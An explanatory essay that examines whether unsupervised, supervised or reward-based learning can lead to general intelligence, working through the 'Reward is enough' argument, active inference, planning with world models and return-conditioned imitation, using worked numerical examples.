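# The limits of unsupervised and supervised learning as routes to general intelligence

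## Three kinds of learning and the argument about them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from data or experience rather than from rules written by a programmer. Textbooks commonly divide it into three kinds. In unsupervised learning, the program finds structure in raw data. In supervised learning, it learns from examples paired with the right answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it receives a score for its actions.

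Researchers have long disagreed about how far each kind of learning can go towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with something like the breadth of human ability. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), four researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued that unsupervised learning offers no way of choosing actions, that supervised learning on human data may stay within what humans already do, and that maximising reward has neither problem. The argument is relevant to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they are trained first by prediction and imitation, and only afterwards by reward.

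### What the learner receives

Silver and colleagues illustrate their case with a robot that has sensors and arms and whose job is to keep a kitchen clean. The same robot can serve as an example of all three kinds of learning.

Suppose its makers give it nothing but a year of video from the kitchen. From this it can learn that plates come in stacks, that a cup pushed past the edge of a table falls, and that sauce left overnight goes hard, but nothing in the video marks a clean kitchen as better than a dirty one. A common way to train a model on such data is to hide part of it and have the model fill in the gap, or to stop the video and have the model predict the next frame. Specialists call this self-supervised learning because the answers come from the data itself. Here it counts as unsupervised learning, since it needs no labels and no score. A model that predicts what will happen next,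 usually given some action, is called a world model.

In supervised learning, the robot's makers attach answers to the data. They might label ten thousand photographs of plates "clean" or "dirty" and train the robot to label plates it has never seen. Or they might record a professional cleaner at work and pair each thing the cleaner saw with what the cleaner did next. Learning to reproduce those actions is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats every recorded action as the correct answer for its situation. The cleaner is the demonstrator, the person or system whose behaviour the data records. Training scores the robot on how well it matches the cleaner's actions, so the kitchen ends up clean only if those actions, as the robot reproduces them, clean it.

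In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot has nobody to copy. It acts and receives a number, which in the example measures cleanliness and might come from an occasional human inspection. The number shows how well things went but not which action would have gone better, so the robot has to try something else to find out. The designer of an RL system must therefore balance repeating what has worked against risking a worse evening for the chance of discovering a better method. This trade-off does not arise in the pure forms of supervised and unsupervised learning.

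In RL, the agent is the part that makes decisions, and everything else is the environment. Silver and colleagues count a kitchen robot's own arms and cameras as part of its environment, along with the kitchen. At each step t, the agent receives an observation Oₜ and picks an action Aₜ. The agent is a function Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where Hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to that point. The environment is a function that produces the next observation, Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), where ηₜ stands for chance. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which often gives a probability to each possible action instead of settling on one.

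Reward is a single number that the agent receives at every step and that measures progress towards the goal at that moment. The agent has to maximise the return, which is the total reward over an episode or a lifetime. The return can be calculated as a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, an average per step, or a discounted sum, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, in which a number γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

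The action with the highest next reward may not have the highest return. Suppose a robot is cleaning a burnt pan. Scrubbing at once earns a reward of 1 and then nothing, because only half the crust comes off, while soaking the pan first earns 0, then 0, then 3. An agent that looked only at the next reward would always scrub. An agent that maximizes return would choose based on γ. With γ at 0.9, the return from soaking is 0.81 × 3, or 2.43, which is more than the 1 from scrubbing, so the robot should soak the pan. With γ at 0.5, the return from soaking drops to 0.75, so the robot should scrub.

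Learning methods also differ in where the experience comes from. In online learning, the agent acts and learns from what follows, while in offline learning it gets a fixed data set and cannot try anything itself. That data set can still include rewards. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a set of recorded transitions, each with a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. The algorithm has to construct a policy from these records alone that will collect as much reward as possible when it is used.

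Learning offline is harder than learning online. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the learner does not know what would have followed from actions that nobody took, and cannot test its guesses. If the cleaner never put the copper pans in the dishwasher, the cleaner's records cannot show directly what happens to copper in a dishwasher. A data set's coverage is the extent to which it contains the situations and actions that a good policy would need. Behavioural cloning is a simple offline method that assumes an expert produced the data. Other offline RL methods can also learn from mediocre behaviour, since the recorded rewards show which actions went badly.

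### How a language model is made

A current language model goes through all three kinds of learning in turn. In the first stage, pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as the sum, over all positions t in a text, of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), averaged over the texts in the collection. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens of text and images for the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The result of pre-training is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on instructions paired with good responses, which is imitation learning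 with text as the action. In the RL stage, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model that has learned what people prefer, or from an automatic check such as a test suite for computer code, which is called a verifiable reward. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes supervised fine-tuning as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste and verifiable rewards as teaching judgement. Developers also add their own steps. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate experts for mathematics, coding and other fields, each with supervised examples and then RL, and afterwards trained a single model to match them all.

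### General intelligence as the achievement of goals

Whether a kind of learning is enough for general intelligence depends on how general intelligence is defined. Silver and colleagues define it as a flexible ability to achieve many different goals in many different settings. Their definition builds on that of the computer scientist John McCarthy, who described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world.

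*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) also set a formal precedent by proposing to measure a machine's intelligence by how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. An experimenter cannot explain a task to a rat, and so guides it with food. A machine may not understand language any better than the rat does, so Legg and Hutter adopted the RL framework, which uses reward in the same way. They acknowledged that the resulting measure has a drawback, because it mixes up skill at the task with success in working out what the task is.

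Legg and Hutter spread the test over many environments, but Silver and colleagues think that one reward in one environment could be enough, provided the environment is rich enough. To maximise cleanliness alone in a real household, the kitchen robot would presumably have to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, handle them, remember where they go, follow conversation well enough to foresee the next mess, and persuade the children to make less mess. They make the same point with a reward that sounds trivial, +1 for each round pebble collected. To keep increasing its total, an agent might need to understand tides, quarry stone and found a company.

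Defining intelligence in terms of goals favours goal-based methods from the outset. If intelligence is the achievement of goals, and reward is the standard way to specify a goal, then maximising reward is a direct route to intelligence and any other method is an indirect one. Richard Sutton, one of the four DeepMind researchers, acknowledged this in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview about the paper, when he said that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

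In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. On this view, high skill gained through unlimited practice shows little intelligence, whatever the goal. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard for AGI at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. This standard does not require non-human goals.

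In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions, including reward optimisation and the ability to predict, and favours prediction. But Chen found that a definition based on prediction alone did not explain how prediction relates to behaviour and benefit, and so added a second element, the ability to gain from one's predictions.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend entirely on the definition chosen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and the claim holds only under a definition based on task performance. The 2021 argument uses the goal-based definition of "intelligence" throughout, including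 in its conclusion.

### The argument of "Reward is enough"

The paper's hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in an environment. This is a claim about the problem an intelligent agent solves. The paper also conjectures that agents which learn by trial and error to maximise reward will become generally intelligent in practice if they are powerful enough and their environment is complex enough. In the AIhub interview, Sutton stressed the hypothesis and said that reward was enough for the problem, not for the solution. Critics have attacked the thesis, including Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. Silver and Sutton returned to the theme in a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience".

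The case against the rival methods comes near the end, in a discussion section that addresses common questions about the hypothesis. The two most important are what else, other than reward maximisation, could be enough for intelligence, and whether a large enough data set could be. Combined, the answers make the following argument.

1. Unsupervised learning and prediction can help an agent to understand its experience, but they supply no principle for choosing actions. In isolation, therefore, they cannot be enough for goal-directed intelligence.
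2. Supervised learning from human data cannot be enough for a general-purpose intelligence, which has to be able to pursue non-human goals in non-human environments.
3. Even where human data is plentiful, imitation may be limited to behaviour that people already exhibit in the data, and so miss new behaviour that solves a problem in an unexpected way.
4. Learning from a fixed data set may be enough only for problems that the data already solves to a large extent.
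5. Learning to maximise reward through interaction with an environment has none of these gaps.

The argument leaves reward maximisation as the only remaining method of those considered. Silver and colleagues do not number their points or present them as a proof by elimination, but the passages fit together that way.

Premise 1 depends on the idea of goal-directed behaviour, which is behaviour that an agent chooses for its expected consequences and that would change if the goal or the consequences changed. A set of McGill University lecture slides, also titled *Reward is Enough*, adds that the world may be too complex to model in full, and that without goals a learner has nothing to focus it on the parts that matter.

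The slides also summarize the case against supervised learning in one line, saying that it addresses the teacher's environment and goal. Premise 2 is based on this idea. For example, a cleaner's recorded movements are those of someone with two hands, working for a person who wants a tidy kitchen. A machine with a different body and purpose may have no human to copy. Premise 3 is an objection that applies even if the goal and setting are human ones, and it concerns the limited range of what imitation can produce.

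Silver and colleagues support premise 4 with the example of a large data set of squirrels collecting nuts, which is unlikely to contain all the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. They grant that a learner can generalise from its data to new problems, but argue that in a complex environment this generalisation will always be imperfect, and that data collected beforehand will often have a negligible chance of including what the agent needs to solve its current problem. The premise covers all offline learning, including learning from data that contains rewards.

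Silver and colleagues' answer to this, in Premise 5, is online interaction. An agent that acts can focus on the problems it faces, find and fix the most pressing gaps in its knowledge, and discover behaviour that earns more reward than anything in the data. Their main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that found new opening sequences in Go, where its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. They offer no guarantee about how much experience such learning would take in a richer world.

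They dismiss several other candidates more briefly. They treat evolution as a case of reward maximisation, with reproductive success as one possible reward among many. Minimising surprise, which some neuroscientists regard as the principle on which brains work, cannot in their view be directed towards a broad range of goals. They consider optimisation in general too abstract, because it does not specify how an agent interacts with anything.

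The most important qualifier in the premises is "in isolation", which limits premise 1 to systems that predict and do nothing else. As written, the premise applies to a base model, if all a base model does is predict, but not to a language model that has gone through pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and RL, because that is not prediction in isolation. Silver and colleagues do not object to prediction as a component. They note that some RL agents learn to predict their observations and use the predictions to plan, and that watching other agents may speed up learning. Premise 2 covers only supervised learning from human data and leaves open what a learner might get from a non-human demonstrator. Premise 3 is only that imitation "may be limited in scope".

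## Why a prediction does not by itself choose an action

The first premise of the 2021 argument is that prediction supplies no principle for choosing actions. This amounts to the correct observation that a term is missing from an equation, but people often draw invalid conclusions from its absence.

### The missing term

A world model gives the probability p(o | h, a) of each possible next observation o, given the history h and the agent's action a. To choose an action, an agent also needs a ranking of outcomes, which p does not determine. This ranking is usually written as a utility function u(o), which gives better outcomes higher numbers. The agent can then calculate the expected utility of each action, which is the sum of p(o | h, a) × u(o) over all outcomes, and take the action with the highest expected utility.

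An agent is in a room with two levers. Lever A warms the room with probability 0.9 and lever B with probability 0.2; otherwise the room ends up cool. Those two probabilities are a complete world model for this problem. On a cold day, the utility u is 1 for warm and 0 for cool, so A has an expected utility of 0.9 and B has 0.2, and the agent should pull A. On a hot day the utilities swap, so A has 0.1 and B has 0.8, and the agent should pull B. The world model is the same on both days, so no amount of further data about the levers would determine which one to pull.

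A predictor trained on what people did has a different problem, because training for accuracy teaches it to match their choices even where another policy would work better. Suppose its data is a log in which people pulled A 70% of the time. If the predictor gives A the probability q, its average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. It therefore learns to give A a probability of 0.7 on both hot and cold days, unless the log also contains some clue to what each person wanted. A machine that pulled levers by sampling from this predictor would warm the room 69% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). Always pulling A would warm it 90% of the time, but a predictor that gave A a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to the other 30% of the log.

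### The objection from action-conditional prediction

Some readers thought Silver and colleagues had dismissed prediction too quickly. In *Reward is Enough for Collective Artificial Intelligence*, an essay written in August 2021, Cotton (2023) asked why they had not considered action-conditional prediction, which forecasts what will follow from each available action. Cotton joked that one might as well declare that "prediction is enough!" and gave the example of a driver entering New York, who can choose a route once someone predicts how long the Lincoln Tunnel and the alternative will each take.

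The driver can choose a route because they already want to arrive sooner. Someone with a sleeping baby in the back might use the same two forecasts to pick the slower route. Cotton also asked about predicting value functions, which estimate the return that will follow from a situation or an action. An agent can act well by choosing the action with the highest predicted return, but the reward is then part of what the model predicts.

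Cotton's claim that the difficulty lies in prediction is more persuasive. In the tunnel example, the ranking is trivial ("shorter is better") and forecasting traffic is hard, so nearly all the intelligence goes into the prediction. This is compatible with Premise 1, which requires something besides prediction, though it could be very small.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who call a language model "just a predictor" may mean that its training objective does not specify an outcome in the world, that the trained model does not try to influence what it predicts, or that nobody can use the model to pursue goals. The lever example has different implications for each claim.

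The loss in next-token prediction does not depend on what the reader wants. It compares the model's probabilities with a recorded text, so it would be the same whether the person reading the output wanted a warm room or a cool one.

The claim about influence does not follow, because it concerns what training has produced, and an objective does not determine how the resulting system works inside. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same brain to keep a vow of celibacy. The essay also describes research at the AI company Anthropic into how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude tracks quantities such as its position in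 the line on helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves, a mechanism nobody could have inferred from the loss function.

There is still some reason to doubt that plain pre-training would produce attempts at influence. The text is already written when training begins, so a model's predictions cannot change the token it has to match, and training cannot reward it for changing that token. This reasoning does not apply to a traffic forecaster whose published forecasts send drivers elsewhere and whose developers keep retraining it on the results, because some of its forecasts can be self-fulfilling. The doubt therefore rests on the data and the training procedure rather than on the model's lack of a utility function.

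The lever example is a counterexample to the claim about use. Anyone who adds a ranking to the world model has a system that pursues a goal, and can change the goal without retraining the model. Silver and colleagues allow for this by restricting their premise to prediction "in isolation".

### Sutton's claim that language models have no goal

Sutton applied the argument to language models in a podcast interview, *Richard Sutton* (2025). The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that these models do have a goal, which is next-token prediction. Sutton replied that this is not a goal because it "doesn't change the world". Predicting the tokens has no influence on which tokens arrive. Sutton accepts McCarthy's goal-based definition of intelligence, so he considers a system without goals to be merely behaving. He added that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a model has nothing to check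 its learning against.

Patel conceded that next-token prediction is not a goal about the external world, so Sutton is right about the training objective. Whether the trained model has goals is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether its behaviour would change if the expected consequences changed.

Sutton also denied that language models have world models. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. If so, a language model is like the predictor trained on the lever log and contains nothing like the odds of 0.9 and 0.2. That is too strict for text. A transcript of a conversation contains both sides, so a model trained on it learns how people tend to answer a remark as well as which remark tends to come next. Patel similarly pointed out that one can ask a model how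 a user is likely to respond. Sutton answered that the model would not be surprised if the user did something else, and would not change as a result. Patel's counterexample was a model that drops a failing approach halfway through a mathematics problem and starts again. Sutton's complaint seems to be about lasting learning after training, which is a real weakness of a model with fixed weights. But this has little to do with goals, since a chess program that has stopped learning still plays for checkmate.

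Patel then brought up reinforcement learning, and said that a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad does seem to have the goal of getting math problems right. Sutton replied that math is different because a system can compute the consequences of a step in a proof, but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world. But he accepted that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof. So by Sutton's own account, "no goal" describes training by prediction alone, not every language model that has since been trained with reward.

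Later in the interview Sutton listed four parts of an agent: a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a transition model that predicts what each action will lead to. He said the transition model is "not learned from reward". The agent learns it by acting and seeing what happens, and reward is only a small part of what the model predicts. Sutton therefore treats prediction as a large part of what an agent does, but he objects to leaving out the part that evaluates the results.

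### Active inference

Active inference, a rival theory from neuroscience, holds that an agent acts on its predictions and needs no separate reward. It is the account of action within Karl Friston's free energy principle. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, questioned whether reinforcement learning was needed to explain good behaviour. They solved the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to back away from a hill before it can climb it, and reported that they did not have to invoke "reward, value or utility". Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, proposed replacing the policy with prior beliefs about the states an agent should occupy.

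The theory defines surprise as −log P(o), so the less probable an observation is under the agent's model, the more surprising it is. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise that the agent can calculate. The agent can reduce free energy by revising its model to fit what it observes, which is perception, or by acting so that what it observes fits the model. The model represents preferences as expectations. An animal whose model gives a high probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees will find being cold surprising, and can remove the surprise by moving somewhere warmer.

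To plan ahead, the agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, G. For cases where the agent can observe the state of the world directly, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define it as

G(a) = Σ Q(s | a) ln [Q(s | a) / C(s)],

where the sum runs over states s, Q is the distribution that the agent predicts if it takes action a, and C is the distribution that it prefers. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. It is zero when they match and grows as they move apart.

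In the lever room, Q gives warm a probability of 0.9 after lever A and 0.2 after lever B. If C also gives warm 0.9, lever A scores 0 because Q's prediction for it matches C, while lever B scores 1.36, so the agent pulls A, which has the lower score. If C gives warm only 0.1, A scores 1.76 and B scores 0.04, so the agent pulls B. The agent needs a different C for each goal, just as it needed a different u.

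Researchers within this tradition recognise that inference alone is not enough to choose an action. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, write that solving a "value-free" inference problem does not by itself produce adaptive behaviour, and that further assumptions must bias the inference towards valuable states. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, describe the preferred distribution as fixed and exogenous, meaning it comes from outside the agent's inference. They also treat minimising expected free energy as a modelling postulate, comparable to the assumption that agents maximise expected utility.

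### The dark room

The best-known objection to the theory is that an agent whose only goal was to avoid surprise would find a dark, silent room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark debated this problem in 2012 in a dialogue between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. The same problem arises in the lever room, because lever A's result is easier to predict than lever B's, with an entropy (average surprise) of 0.33 against 0.50 in natural-log units. An agent that chose only by predictability would therefore pull A even in a heatwave.

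Friston, the physicist in the dialogue, gave what has become the standard reply. Surprise is always relative to a model, so an agent minimises the entropy of its sensations given its model, H(s | m), rather than their entropy alone, H(s). An animal that has evolved to expect a varied world will find a dark room surprising and leave it. Cave-dwelling species stay because their models fit the dark. When the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised the objection again, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gave much the same answer, that what an agent minimises depends on the model belonging to its species and its own history.

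Thornton worried that this reply takes the right model for granted. Sun and Firestone (2020) developed this worry in *The Dark Room Problem*, arguing that hunger will not drive a pure predictor out of the room, since someone lying in the dark can accurately predict that they will get hungrier and then die. If the agent leaves because it predicts that it does not linger in dark rooms, then a similar prediction could explain anything, such as people dancing because they predict that they will not stay still. They also point out that an agent can fix a mismatch between prediction and world by changing either one. A thirsty person who predicts drinking can find water or stop predicting that they will drink, and the second is often easier.

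Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, responded that goals are predictions held with high precision, the weight an agent gives them against contrary evidence. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, and others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. This explains why the thirsty person drinks instead of changing the prediction. But a prediction that keeps its weight because the body needs it to come true functions as a desire.

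Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) gave a different answer in *Curious Inferences*. An agent that minimises free energy over a long future has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will leave the room to explore. This gives the agent a reason to leave without assuming that it prefers particular sensations, but it does not give the agent a reason to look for water. The paper also describes the free energy principle as a framework for generating testable hypotheses, not a testable hypothesis itself, which concedes part of the complaint that the principle can accommodate any behaviour.

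Silver and colleagues rejected surprise minimisation as too narrow in its goals, and added that it might therefore miss abilities that particular goals require, such as the tactics needed for checkmate. This is a fair criticism of an agent that seeks only predictability, and of an animal whose expectations evolution has fixed, but not of active inference as engineers use it, because they can specify any preferences they like, including one for checkmate. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, describes a form of control with no explicit reward function, in which preferred future observations are part of the model.

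### Whether a preference differs from a reward

If a designer can write any goal into the preferred distribution, that distribution may seem to be a reward function under another name. Converting between the two is easy. Sweeney and colleagues take the logarithm of a preferred distribution to get a utility, and Da Costa and colleagues turn a reward R into a preferred distribution by making C(s) proportional to exp(βR(s)), where β sets how strongly the agent favours rewarding states.

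Yet the two can lead to different actions, because matching a distribution differs from maximising a score. The table compares the result of applying the formula for G to the lever room with the result for an agent that maximises the expected value of the corresponding utility, the logarithm of C.

| Preferred probability of warm | G for lever A | G for lever B | Lever with lowest G | Lever with highest expected utility |
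|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 1.36 | A | A |
| 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.26 | B | A |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | B | Either |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.04 | B | B |

At 0.55, the active inference agent mildly prefers a warm room but still pulls lever B, which will probably leave the room cool. The agent is trying to make the room warm about 55% of the time, and lever B's 20% chance of warmth is closer to that target by this measure than lever A's 90%. The utility maximiser pulls lever A, because any preference for warmth, however slight, favours the lever more likely to produce it.

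The disagreement disappears once the preference is strong enough. With a reward of 1 for warm and 0 for cool, a preferred probability of 0.55 corresponds to a β of about 0.2, and the active inference agent switches to lever A when β passes 0.25. Da Costa and colleagues prove the general result that, as β grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, it is the one that leaves future states most uncertain.

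For the standard form of active inference, their result guarantees the best choice only when the agent plans a single step ahead. This is because the standard form scores a first action by adding up contributions from every plan that begins with it, including plans that the agent would have no reason to carry through. A newer form, sophisticated inference, assumes that the agent will also choose well later, and works backwards from the end. In the same limit of large β, it gives the reward-maximising choice over any finite number of steps. The proofs assume that the agent already knows how the world responds to its actions and which states carry reward.

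When an agent cannot observe the state of the world directly, expected free energy includes a term for the information an action is likely to yield, so exploration is part of the objective. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the designer usually has to arrange for exploration separately, though the reward can include a term for it. Sutton told Patel that an agent's reward should probably include a component for its growing understanding of its environment.

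The theories also differ in where they represent the goal. Active inference, as Millidge and colleagues describe it, builds the goal into the agent's model of the world, so the model predicts preferred outcomes more often than the evidence warrants. A related method, control as inference, leaves the model accurate and represents the goal with a separate variable. This separation is useful for a machine that has to serve many goals, because its operator can change the goal without changing the model. Sweeney and colleagues show that active inference can have this advantage too, since their version keeps the distribution of preferred outcomes separate from the model.

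The most serious challenge to premise 1 comes from agents that nobody has given a goal. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) compared an active inference agent with two reinforcement learners on FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice to a target without falling into a hole. Without a reward, the active inference agent and a reinforcement learner that tracked its uncertainty kept seeking information about their surroundings, but a simpler learner using Q-learning did not. An agent can rank actions by information gain, which it computes from its own model, so a predictor with this rule added has a way to choose what to do without an outside reward.

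Sajid and colleagues then let the agent learn its preferences from experience, so it came to prefer the outcomes it found it could reach. The agent settled into a niche. They note that, in reinforcement learning terms, such a niche might even minimise reward. A kitchen robot built this way would have a reason to act, but it might come to prefer whatever state the kitchen was usually in, even a dirty one.

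## Adding a goal to a predictive model

A designer can make a predictive model serve a goal by supplying the goal separately, such as the ranking of outcomes in the lever example. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the task g an input to the policy alongside the history h, written π(a | h, g). Zhu assumes that someone provides g and that the agent has to work out what it needs to know about its surroundings. Methods for connecting g to a model's predictions differ in where they introduce the goal and how they fail.

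### Planning with a world model

The most direct method is planning. A planner needs a world model, the current state, a list of possible actions and a goal test, which is a rule for deciding whether a state satisfies the goal. It uses the model to predict the state after each possible action, then after each action that could follow, and so on until a predicted state passes the test. It then outputs the sequence of actions that led to that state. With 10 actions available at each step, there are 100,000 five-step sequences, so planners usually estimate how far each predicted state is from the goal and extend the most promising sequences first.

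The world model can come from next-token prediction. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on 100,000 random action sequences from each of five puzzles, such as stacking blocks and ferrying cars between ports. Special tokens listed the facts that were true at the start and tested which were true at the end. The other tokens were actions, and the network had to learn which actions were possible at each point without being shown the states in between.

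After training, the researchers queried the network about each fact (the larger puzzles had between 50 and 100) after every action, and used the answers to write rules for what each action requires and changes. To stack block A on block B, for example, the gripper must be holding A and nothing can be on top of B. Afterwards, A is on B and the gripper is empty. They gave these rules to a standard planning program, with a starting state and a goal. The same rules work for any goal that the facts can describe.

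With rules extracted from sequences as short as those in training, the planner solved 98% to 100% of the larger problems. With rules extracted from longer sequences, it solved 0% to 32% when the rules came from two standard transformer designs, because these networks did not predict reliably beyond the lengths they had trained on. It still solved at least 93% with rules from a third design, whose attention favours the most recent relevant action. The planner was the same in every case, so the failures came from the model.

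A planner can also choose a poor plan because the model overrates it. Suppose it compares 100 plans, one of which works 90% of the time and the rest 50%. The model rates 95% of plans correctly but wrongly predicts certain success for the others. The chance that it overrates at least one of the 99 poor plans is 1 − 0.95⁹⁹, or over 99%. The planner prefers an overrated plan to one correctly rated at 90%, so it will usually choose a plan that works only half the time. Comparing more plans makes this more likely, because the planner selects whatever the model overrates most. Engineers can limit the damage by planning again after every action, or by penalising plans on which several separately trained models disagree.

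### Predicting the action from the outcome

Upside-down reinforcement learning, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2019, and the Decision Transformer of 2021 both work without a planner. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the Decision Transformer trains on recorded trajectories in which each step consists of the return still to come, the state and the action. It learns the probability p(a | s, R) of each action a, given the state s and the return R that followed. An operator then enters a high value for R, and the agent carries out the action the model predicts. The training is ordinary supervised learning, but the operator can specify a goal through the input.

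Conditioning on a high return can fail because the return may have come from luck. Suppose a safe action always returns 5, while a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Both appear equally often in the data. Every record with a return of 10 is a gamble, so a model conditioned on 10 gambles every time and gets an average return of 1. The table gives the results for several targets.

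| Target return | Safe actions among matching records | Average return obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1 |
| 5 or more | 91% | 4.64 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 0 | 0% | 1 |

More data would not help, since these are already the exact proportions. An operator could avoid the problem by asking for 5. But to know that 5 is the right target, they would have to compare the average returns of the two actions, and the method was supposed to make that calculation unnecessary.

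In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proved that a target is reliably achievable only if knowing that a trajectory reached it doesn't change the probabilities of how the environment responded along the way. In the example above, knowing that the return was 10 raises the probability that the gamble paid off from 0.1 to 1, so a return of 10 is not reliably achievable. They also tested a Decision Transformer on three tasks where the best possible average score was 1. It scored −0.02 on a gambling task, 0.80 on the board game Connect Four and 0.57 on the puzzle 2048.

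Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded trajectories into groups that carry no information about luck, then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average. This works by restoring the expected return, which outcome conditioning had left out. In the example, all the gambles would go into one group with an average of 1 and the safe actions into another with an average of 5, so asking for the highest available return would produce the safe action. ESPER scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81 on the same tasks.

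*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also summarises a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues of when return conditioning finds the best policy. The environment must be nearly deterministic, the data must cover what an expert would do, and each return must correspond to a single best action. These conditions are stricter than those for dynamic programming methods, which calculate the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it.

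Dynamic programming can also join parts of different trajectories, which is hard for return conditioning. Imagine that a cleaning robot has records of three evenings:

- It went from the hall to the kitchen and wiped the counter, for a return of 2.
- It went from the hall to the living room and dusted, for a return of 4.
- It went from the pantry to the kitchen and loaded the dishwasher, for a return of 10.

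The best plan from the hall is to go to the kitchen and load the dishwasher. Dynamic programming can find it, because the third evening shows that being in the kitchen is worth 10, and the first shows how to get there from the hall. A return-conditioned model was trained on no example of a return of 10 from the hall, so it has to extrapolate if the operator asks for 10. If the operator instead asks for 4, the best return on record from the hall, the robot dusts the living room.

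A more cautious version of the method imitates only the attempts that succeeded. Developers of language models often do this by sampling many answers, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them. Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact imitation of successes never makes a policy worse, as long as "success" measures the real objective. For graded returns, one can mark each trajectory as a success with a probability proportional to its return. In the gamble example, dividing the returns by 10 gives the safe action a success rate of 0.5 and the gamble 0.1. Safe actions then make up 83% of the successes, so imitating the successes raises the average return from 3 to 4.33.

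Russo also calculated the size of the improvement. For a single choice, the relative gain is (s/m)², where s is the standard deviation of success rates across actions and m is their average. Here that is (0.2/0.3)², or 44%. When the actions' success rates differ little, the gain is close to zero. In Russo's example of two actions with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, one round of imitation raises the overall rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, although always taking the better action would achieve 0.505.

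Counting only very high returns as successes can speed this up, but setting the threshold too high brings back the gambling problem. Russo simulated 100 options, of which one reliably returned about 0.9 and the rest averaged 0.5 but varied widely from one try to the next. Moderately high thresholds picked out the reliable option, while extreme ones favoured the volatile options and made the policy worse than before. Luck is less of a concern when a language model writes an answer by itself, because each token it chooses is added to the text, but it matters again when the model interacts with a person whose replies it cannot control.

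Imitating successes is also closely related to reinforcement learning. Russo showed that if the model takes one small training step on its successes before collecting new attempts, the step points in the same direction as an update from REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model still trains with the imitation loss, and the goal comes from selecting successful attempts.

### Practising before anyone names the goal

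An agent can also explore without any reward and learn things that will be useful once it has a goal. In skill discovery, a policy π(a | s, z) chooses an action a based on the state s and a code z that selects one of its skills. Training maximises the mutual information between s and z, which makes it as easy as possible to identify each skill from the states it leads to. A kitchen robot might learn to go to the sink with one code and to circle the table with another. Someone must still provide a reward before the robot can tell which skill is useful. It can then try each skill and keep the best, or use the skills as a starting point for further learning.

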